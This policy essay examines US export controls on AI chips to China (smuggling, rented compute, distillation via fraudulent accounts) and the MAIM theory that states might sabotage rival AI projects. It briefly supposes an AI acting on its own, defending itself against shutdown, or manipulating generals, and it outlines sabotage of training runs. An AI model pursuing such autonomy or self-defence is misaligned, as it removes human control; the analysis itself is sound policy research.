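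Few H200s arrived at first. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The US allowed each company perhaps 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

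In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, which would pay for fewer than 100,000 H200s at the usual price of around $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the Reuters figure is too high.

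On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the main advocate of the sales, had left the company the week before. As of December 2026, American rules still allow H200 sales to China, but Nvidia is not making any. Its two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain off limits.

Several bills would tighten the rules further. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms in exported chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

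### Chips and machines made in China

No one outside Huawei knows exactly how many AI chips it makes. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even on that assumption, after adjusting for the chips' speed, it found that Huawei would supply 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

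In that scenario Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, and its share falls only because Nvidia grows even faster. Nvidia's worldwide output is also a demanding standard, since China would never have bought all of it. Still, the calculation shows that Huawei could not soon replace Nvidia as a supplier to the world, and probably not even to China.

Some of Huawei's chips contain processors that weren't made in China. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei used other design companies to order its Ascend AI processors from TSMC. According to Gregory Allen of CSIS, TSMC made more than two million processors this way. Huawei used them in chips it sold over the following years, so its sales in that period make Chinese factories look more capable than they were.

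Huawei plans to produce 750,000 of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. The company rates the chip at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 8,000. The whole year's production would therefore match about 380,000 H200s. If Reuters was right about the stock in Hong Kong, Beijing was holding back more computing power for the sake of self-reliance than Huawei plans to produce in the year.

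American export totals aren't good evidence of how much the controls on chipmaking machines matter. Exports of this equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell 38% to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to census data that the Congressional Research Service cites. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by the end of 2022, and the new rules applied only to the last three months of that year. The data also omit sales that go through other countries. The controls probably do matter, because Chinese factories still have to manage without ASML's best equipment.

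### Smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because the estimate is based on scattered accounts of smuggling. The middle estimate is 70% of the 200,000 chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. If the middle estimate is roughly right, smuggling was one of China's main sources of advanced chips.

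Prosecutions account for much less smuggling than CNAS estimated. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 chips. Officials may be catching only a few per cent of smuggled chips, or there may be less smuggling than CNAS thought.

In November 2026 researchers reported that leading open-weight models from Chinese companies contain numerical patterns that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. This was a new kind of evidence, though American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using such chips. Anyone can examine the published weights, but the patterns can at most identify the hardware. They can't show whether the chips were in a Chinese data centre, where they would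 have been contraband, or in a Malaysian one that rented them out.

### Rented compute

Renting advanced chips abroad seemed to be legal, so a Chinese company that couldn't import them could pay a foreign data centre to run its programs and send back the results over the internet. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but a company that could rent them openly had little reason to smuggle them.

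BIS restricted the practice with a new rule on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Sites that work together as a single system count as one. Chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule finally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

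The new limit is low enough to affect serious AI work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed the industry in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. H800s have the same processors as H100s, so the cluster totalled about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit.

The rule is less certain to survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was a service and so lay outside its authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now claims that a 2023 rule had forbidden these rentals all along. A company facing penalties for deals it made in 2024 would therefore have a good argument in court.

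Two reactions to the rule suggest that rented compute was important. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that it "sets everyone back in China". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. At the rate of Nvidia's last quarter, legal sales to China would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. The Jefferies figure may include lost sales to other customers in the five newly restricted countries, so it is at best a rough guide to Chinese demand. But for three years the controls on chip shipments probably left open a route worth several times as much as legal sales to China.

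### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, gives Chinese labs some of the benefit of American chips without access to them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its claims should be treated with some caution, though in making them it also admitted that its own security had failed.

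Chip controls can do little about distillation. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights would not have helped either, because a distiller needs only a model's outputs. Preventing distillation is mostly up to American labs, which can check their customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns of questions. Better checks would also make the chip controls more effective, because American labs would keep more of the lead that their extra compute should give them.

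### What Chinese labs say is holding them back

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow links by setting aside about a seventh of each processor to manage traffic between chips. A year after V3, they wrote in their report on V3.2 that its knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the best closed models because they had used less compute to train it. Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

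DeepSeek's admission is fairly good evidence of a chip shortage, because a company announcing a new model would normally rather not list the model's flaws. Labs that are behind do have a reason to blame their equipment, and Chinese executives may also be hoping for government help, but the complaints have been consistent across several years and companies. They establish that Chinese labs are short of chips, but not that American controls are the main reason, since the labs would also have trouble matching American budgets.

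DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that export controls have failed, although people often cite it. The company trained V3 on chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell, so the model's success mostly reflects a loophole in the first rules rather than the effect of the stricter ones that replaced them.

### The case that controls buy time

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with that trend for a model several months behind the frontier. He argued that labs reinvest the savings in training better models because those models are worth so much. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars by 2026 or 2027. China could smuggle tens of thousands of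 chips, but he doubted that it could smuggle millions. Export controls might therefore determine whether China had such systems or only the United States and its allies did.

Most of this reasoning has held up, but Amodei expected controls to matter more as the number of chips grew, and the benchmarks don't clearly show that. The Chinese lag on them is still close to its earlier average of seven months. Distillation and rented compute may have hidden the effect, in which case the lag should grow if American labs and the new rule manage to restrict both. The same lag in months has also come to mean a larger gap in capability as progress has accelerated. Still, defenders of controls who predict a growing lag should count a constant one as mild evidence against their prediction.

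### The case that they backfire

The opposing case is that controls give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls have accelerated Chinese investment and may have reduced the revenue American companies spend on research. Critics warned BIS early on that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones, and Chinese chips have since taken much of the market Nvidia used to dominate.

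But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its main state investment fund for chips raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. The last increase was the largest, which fits the claim that controls sped up China's investment, but spending was already rising. Washington had also restricted Huawei since 2019, so even the second round came after the first American measures. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing discouraged purchases of the first and restricted imports of the second. This is a problem for the argument that the US should sell China chips to keep it dependent, because Beijing recognised that aim and resisted it.

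The controls have cost Nvidia less than once seemed likely. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* puts China at roughly 13% of Nvidia's revenue. When the government restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. But in November 2026 Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that the new rule on rented compute would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for every chip. If demand weakened, the lost Chinese sales would start to reduce revenue. Toolmakers are less protected because many of their potential customers are factories in China.

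The effects of Chinese retaliation are harder to measure. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, and it promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule. The chip-design software episode suggests that the United States cannot sustain some controls while it depends on Chinese magnets.

The complaint that controls come too late is the easiest to document. Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and H800s, and more than a year to buy H20s. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes a long time to write its rules, often signals them in advance, and leaves important companies off its lists. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, could still buy American equipment in September 2025, when the Service wrote. Critics on both sides cite these delays, either to argue that controls do not work or to argue that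 BIS should write them faster.

### China without controls

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate, because there is no identical country without them to compare China with, and other events make a before-and-after comparison unreliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rules, and American companies then began spending on data centres at a rate that Chinese companies might not have matched even without the controls. Part of the American advantage in compute is therefore due to money, and another part is due to Beijing's own import restrictions.

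A rough calculation still helps to narrow the possibilities. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in compute, which is four doublings, is worth about thirteen months. If every doubling is worth the same, each one is worth about three and a quarter months. Let *k* be the number of times more compute China would have had without controls. The time the controls have bought is then

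3.25 × log₂(*k*) months

If China would have had twice as much compute without export controls, the controls have delayed its AI progress by about three months. The delay is six and a half months if it would have had four times as much, and one month if Chinese companies would have bought only a quarter more, perhaps for lack of money. Distillation would roughly halve each of these figures.

So the controls have probably lengthened the American lead by somewhere between a couple of weeks and half a year. The calculation covers only the lag between models, and a shortage of chips also limits how many copies China can run. It also leaves out the long-run effect. If controls lead China to make enough good chips of its own sooner, they may give the United States a slightly larger lead now and a smaller one in the 2030s. Nobody will be able to test that for years, and even then people will disagree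 about what would have happened without the controls.

### Whether the controls need the China-lead argument

BIS originally justified the chip rules on grounds that did not depend on a race to AGI, or even on AGI being possible. In the 2023 rule it cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and said that China wanted AI to help it surpass American and allied military power. The January 2026 rule loosened the controls but gave more prominence to staying ahead, with conditions meant to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed America's.

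Many of the controls can be justified on narrower military or human rights grounds, without the argument from a Chinese lead in AI. Cadence, an American software company, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that the US government had blacklisted over supercomputers linked to nuclear work. In 2019 the first Trump administration blacklisted the camera maker Hikvision and several AI companies over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

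Military concerns can also support restricting chip exports to all of China, up to a point. BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers there, and Beijing deliberately mixes military and civilian industry. If officials can't tell which chips the Chinese military will use, they have a reason to restrict all of them.

But these grounds do not really explain limits on quantity. An army can do a lot of weapons research with a few thousand chips, and China already has many times that number, so halving its total would still leave enough for the army. Facial recognition does not need the best chips either, and China built much of its surveillance system with ordinary ones. A limit on how many chips Tencent may rent in Malaysia makes sense mainly if the total matters, either because it determines who leads in AI or because an army might one day want to run AI systems on a very large scale. BIS's November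 rule exempted systems that recommend videos and products, which suggests that BIS was worried about powerful AI rather than Chinese computing in general.

Justifying the broadest controls therefore requires some version of the China-lead argument, but a modest version is enough. A supporter only has to believe that a few months' delay is worth the lost sales and the retaliation, not that a Chinese lead would be permanent. Officials can also reverse the controls, as they have already done several times, if that belief turns out to be wrong.

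The H200 policy doesn't fit either justification well. A buyer's promise to screen customers doesn't make a chip that could help design weapons any safer. And if the aim is to limit China's total compute, a cap that lets China have half as many H200s as American users is very generous. Beijing's import policy, not the American cap, kept the number down.

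## The theory that threats of sabotage could keep the peace

Export controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by half a year at most, too little to reassure anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will permanently dominate the rest. Some strategists expect fear of this to make governments sabotage each other's AI projects. They also think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by discouraging every country from trying to dominate.

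### Why a state might attack a rising rival

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but its rival knows that no court can enforce the promise.

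Suppose two states have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would settle who gets both. The declining state would win it with probability 0.8, but if it waits a year its chance falls to 0.3. War costs it 0.2 in either year. Fighting now is then worth

2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4

This year, the rising state can offer at most the whole of the first prize for peace. Next year it will be the stronger side, and it will concede no more than its rival could get by fighting, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks. The rising state would promise a larger share of the second prize to avoid the war, but a year later it would have no reason to keep that promise.

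If war costs the declining state 0.7, fighting now is worth only 0.9. It would gain nothing by fighting next year either, so its rival could keep the whole second prize. But peace could still be worth 1 to the declining state because of the first prize, so it has no reason to attack. With these odds, it has a reason to attack only if war costs it less than 0.6.

Nuclear weapons can push the losses from war far above that. Suppose a nuclear attack on its cities would inflict a loss of 20 on the declining state, ten times everything at stake. A war that otherwise inflicted a loss of 0.2 would stop being worthwhile once the chance of nuclear retaliation passed 2%. This helps explain why nuclear-armed states have put up with large shifts in power, such as China's economic rise, without a major war.

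Superintelligence could make attacking a rival look more worthwhile in two ways. Sabotaging an AI project might harm the attacker far less than a war would, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. And a state that expected its rival's AI to disable its nuclear weapons would fear for its independence, which is worth much more than a share of future gains, so even a dangerous attack could look worthwhile.

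### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, built a theory of deterrence on these possibilities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, wrote it with Schmidt, the former chair of the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every rival. They also think that a state in a hurry might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives other states a reason to wreck the project before its owners finish it.

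Promises would not reassure those states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the theory, that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself by training its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. China would also have to verify that the AI really had the rule and that nobody could train it out.

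Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to act against a rival's AI project in stages, starting with the mildest measures, which gives the rival a chance to back down. The state would first use espionage to learn what its rival was building. It could then use insiders or hackers to sabotage the training covertly, and later launch open cyberattacks, for example to disable the cooling or the power supply. If that failed, it might bomb the data centres. The most severe step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

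Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible today because frontier AI depends on scarce chips and huge buildings, and most labs have lax security. They add that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

To maintain MAIM, the resulting stand-off, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to tell the other which projects it would treat as a threat and how its response would escalate. They want both sides to accept inspections, so that neither mistakes a consumer chatbot for a bid for dominance. They also want governments to put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

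The theory applies to an American project as much as to a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would itself invite sabotage, and a congressional commission had recommended something very similar four months earlier. American labs are ahead, so they are currently the more likely targets. The theory therefore doesn't support sabotaging Chinese labs while American ones race on. Their article for TIME blurred this point. It said that MAIM would "maintain strategic advantage", although the regime is supposed to stop either side from getting too far ahead, and it urged Washington to expand its cyberattack capabilities.

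The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the resemblance is superficial. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the rest. The main differences are these:

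| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Warning | Sensors detect the missiles | Spies see chips and buildings, but may misjudge what the AI can do |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the bid succeeds |
| Result of the response | Almost certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
| Identity of the attacker | Clear | Possibly hidden |
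| Risk of losing control | Weapons do not launch themselves | The AI might act on its own |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging a system of prevention by the standards of retaliation. They say MAIM doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, because states would sabotage a project when it became threatening rather than wait for an attack. This answers some of the seven points but makes the problem of warning worse, because a government sabotaging an AI project would be acting on a forecast rather than responding to an attack it knows has happened, as it would after a nuclear explosion.

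### A threshold that is hard to see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, develops this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and doesn't show up in a satellite photograph. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. Arnold expects progress to come in spurts and to involve many labs and sites, which would make it hard for any intelligence service to keep up. Each side could also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

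Spying can itself start a crisis. American spies who break into a Chinese lab to learn how far it has got could also steal the designs American labs need to catch up. The lab's owners can't tell whether the spies meant to monitor its progress or steal its designs, and may well assume theft.

Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Alternatively, American spies might miss a new design that gave China a decisive lead. A government that fears the second mistake will tend to make the first more often.

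False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if an intelligence agency were quite good at identifying real threats. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 20 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that the agency recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so a government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong more than five times in six.

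Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement. Nobody knows how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence. They think it would take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that it might happen too fast for that.

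Even a slow recursion might have no clear beginning, because labs hand over research to AI a little at a time. OpenAI's use of AI for its own coding has grown very fast, but no single day stood out as the time for a rival to object. A state could move towards full automation in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exact thresholds. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but the uncertainty probably makes Russian pilots more careful.

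These are good examples of uncertainty about the response, but everyone would notice a national blackout or a fighter jet over Estonia. With an AI project, a rival might not know whether the forbidden act had taken place. This uncertainty is more dangerous because a lab could provoke an attack without crossing any line it knew of.

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopted their proposals. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. But that doesn't settle whether a government should threaten sabotage when it can't see clearly what its rivals are doing.

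### Threatening a delay

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that an action would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty that would make the rival regret succeeding. An alarm that locks the safe deters burglars by denial, and the threat of prison deters them by punishment. The lower steps of the MAIM ladder work mainly by denial, because they damage only the AI project.

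Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, that threats of sabotage give a state little reason to give up its AI programme. The state would lose the programme whether it complied or carried on until a rival destroyed it, so it has little more to lose by defying the threat.

If a successful AI project would be worth 100 to a state and attempting it costs 5, the state gains on average from trying unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 95%. If the saboteur also threatens punishment that would inflict a further loss of 50 whenever the sabotage succeeds, a chance of about 63% is enough to deter the state. But punishing the state would mean attacking things other than the AI project. MIRI considers such attacks less stable and more likely to lead to a wider war.

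Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could be anywhere near 95% reliable, since the victim could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice any tampering and restart from the last good copy. Simulations and the record of past attacks could help estimate how long the delay would last, but a state that expects to rule the world is unlikely to give up over a delay of a few months.

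If both sides sabotage each other continually, and each loses two months of progress in every six, both advance at two-thirds of their former speed. The leader's advantage in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs nine months instead of six to make the same progress. The follower could close the gap if only it carried out sabotage, but if the leader responds in kind, the follower may gain only time.

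Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a very determined state might race anyway, but say that threats would still be useful. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that MAIM would stop states from bidding for dominance, but it relies on attacks actually taking place, and every attack risks retaliation.

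Theft may be a better way to reduce a lead. A defender of the theory, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing a model's weights should count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft also gives the victim less reason to retaliate than destruction would. But a second copy of the model may make it more likely that somebody loses control of it.

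### Whether anyone would strike, or back down

Delaney's review of the theory assumes that the United States is ahead, and breaks the prediction into three claims:

- China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

He puts the chances at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the claims before it are true, and multiplies them to get about 25%. These are personal judgements, and small changes to them would change the result considerably. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%.

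There are good reasons to doubt that Beijing would see the danger in time. Delaney says that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in his chapter of the September 2025 book from Perry World House and RAND that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American labs rather than destroy them. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private company.

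Beijing might also be too frightened to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer an uncertain risk of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Countries currently accept the training of AI models but not missile strikes on data centres, so whoever fired first would also have to overturn the accepted rules.

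Hendrycks and Khoja expect those rules to change, as nuclear doctrine did. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and need little encouragement to do so. This is a good argument that China would prepare for sabotage, but a weaker one that its leaders would order it, since armed forces make many plans they never carry out.

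If China were ahead, the United States would have to do the sabotage and Beijing would have to give in, so Delaney's figures might not apply. Washington would probably be quicker to expect the worst, because American officials already discuss AGI as a decisive weapon much more than Chinese officials do. It is harder to guess whether Beijing would back down. It has more control over its companies and could order a project to stop, but it would not want to appear to be obeying Washington.

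### Retaliation and hardening

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the coercion lies in the bid for total dominance, which could even be considered an act of war. Their reply holds only if the target really is making such a bid, and an attacker with poor intelligence may be wrong about that.

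Mueller explains why the most effective attacks would also be the hardest to carry out safely. Crippling the whole American AI industry by force would take more than a few small attacks, and the American nuclear arsenal does much to deter an attack on that scale. The same is largely true of China, despite its smaller arsenal. Below some threshold, attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. An attacker can stay safely below it, but small and deniable attacks usually do less damage.

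Threatening an equal response doesn't solve the problem for the leader. A country that is losing the race may gladly give up its own AI programme to destroy a better one, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader would then have to threaten something more valuable than the other side's data centres, such as its ports or its army, and the other side might not believe the threat.

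Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage alone would discourage a bid for dominance. But they also say that early, limited attacks would serve as a warning to a rival that it had crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage can't do that very well. If a training run fails, the engineers may blame a bug, and even if they find evidence of tampering, they may not know which country was responsible or what it wanted them to stop doing. An attacker that wants to send a clear warning has to identify itself and accept the risk of retaliation.

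Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative for a country determined to win the race, which is to harden its data centres, hide its progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime with no agreed red lines. Mueller cautions that hardening is expensive and may slow the project it protects. It may also achieve little if it leaves a weak point, because an attacker can choose between chip factories, power lines, software and researchers.

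A government has to choose between these approaches, because they call for opposite policies. Mueller notes that a state can make its threat to retaliate more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places. Delaney says that people who favour MAIM should not want labs to have the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see what the labs are doing and to have an alternative to bombing them. But weaker security would also help criminals and other governments steal model weights, and nobody has explained how to make labs accessible only to Chinese intelligence.

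### Drawing the line earlier

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to do that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening to sabotage something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or the electricity grid. But most governments would resist such blackmail, and any information they handed over would be suspect.

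MIRI proposes moving the red line to an earlier stage that outsiders can observe, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Waiting until a lab has automated its research leaves almost no margin for error, especially as developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make it more capable after training. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but it would also delay some of the benefits of AI. MIRI accepts that delay because it wants to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether.

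Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines if they come with inspections, so the two sides are closer on this than they first appear. It is harder to say who would accept such a limit. The United States has far more compute than China, so American companies would reach almost any limit on it first. The proposal could make both countries safer, but it is arms control backed by a threat of force, and it would stop the United States from extending its lead.

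### Fearon's doubts about the threat

Fearon's commitment problem provides the best reason to fear a preventive attack, but he sees little reason for one over AGI. He argues in his chapter of the 2025 book that AI would not end a country's vulnerability to nuclear weapons, much as Winter-Levy and Lalwani do. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal. A country that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, the way gangs smuggle drugs.

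Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, wars between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI has much less to lose by waiting than the example of the two prizes implies. He concludes that the fear of China getting AGI first gives the United States less reason for extreme measures. He would pay more attention to terrorists with home-made biological weapons and to propaganda that destroys trust.

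His argument has limits, some of which he points out himself. China might use AGI to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Small improvements in first-strike weapons could also make both sides more nervous during a crisis, and trying to restore the balance would be expensive and perhaps dangerous. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash generals, though such an AI might create bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

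Mueller adds that peace depends on what leaders believe, whether or not it is true. If Fearon is right but the president thinks a Chinese AGI will soon disarm the United States, the danger of a preventive attack is just as real. Anyone who exaggerates what AGI could do therefore makes an attack more likely. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it, which would give leaders time to correct some of their mistakes.

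Other contributors disagree about whether speed would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that competitors in a fast race cut corners on safety and security, and that a state which believes it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. Kreps's conclusion depends heavily on openness, which is unlikely between rivals who threaten to sabotage each other.

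Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that ordinary arms control would be difficult because military and civilian AI often use the same chips and software, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This could reduce false alarms about those systems. It would be less useful for spotting a bid for superintelligence, because a company could build a very powerful system as a commercial product and its government could take it over later.

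### How preparing to strike speeds up the race

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the other state responds in ways that leave both worse off. Sabotage creates a severe one because the tools that could stop a dangerous Chinese project could also keep every Chinese project behind. Beijing can see the tools but has to guess which use Washington intends.

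China could respond by hiding its most advanced work and spreading out its chips, which would make false alarms more common and attacks less effective. It could also speed up development, because a finished system might defend itself, or at least be too widely copied to destroy.

The threat of sabotage can give an AI project a strong incentive to hurry. Suppose a project faces a 5% chance each month that a rival will destroy it. If it needs 24 months to finish, its chance of surviving until then is about 29%. If its managers skip most of the safety testing and finish in 12 months, the chance rises to 54%. Without the threat, skipping the tests would still save time but wouldn't make the project more likely to survive. Threats meant to prevent a reckless race could therefore lead projects to do less safety testing.

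Hendrycks and Khoja's idea of threatening only the riskiest methods is the best answer to this. If careful projects face no risk of attack, nobody has to rush to finish one. But the saboteur must be able to tell careful projects from reckless ones, and the managers of careful projects must trust it to do so and not to attack them for some other reason. Secrecy makes both conditions harder to meet.

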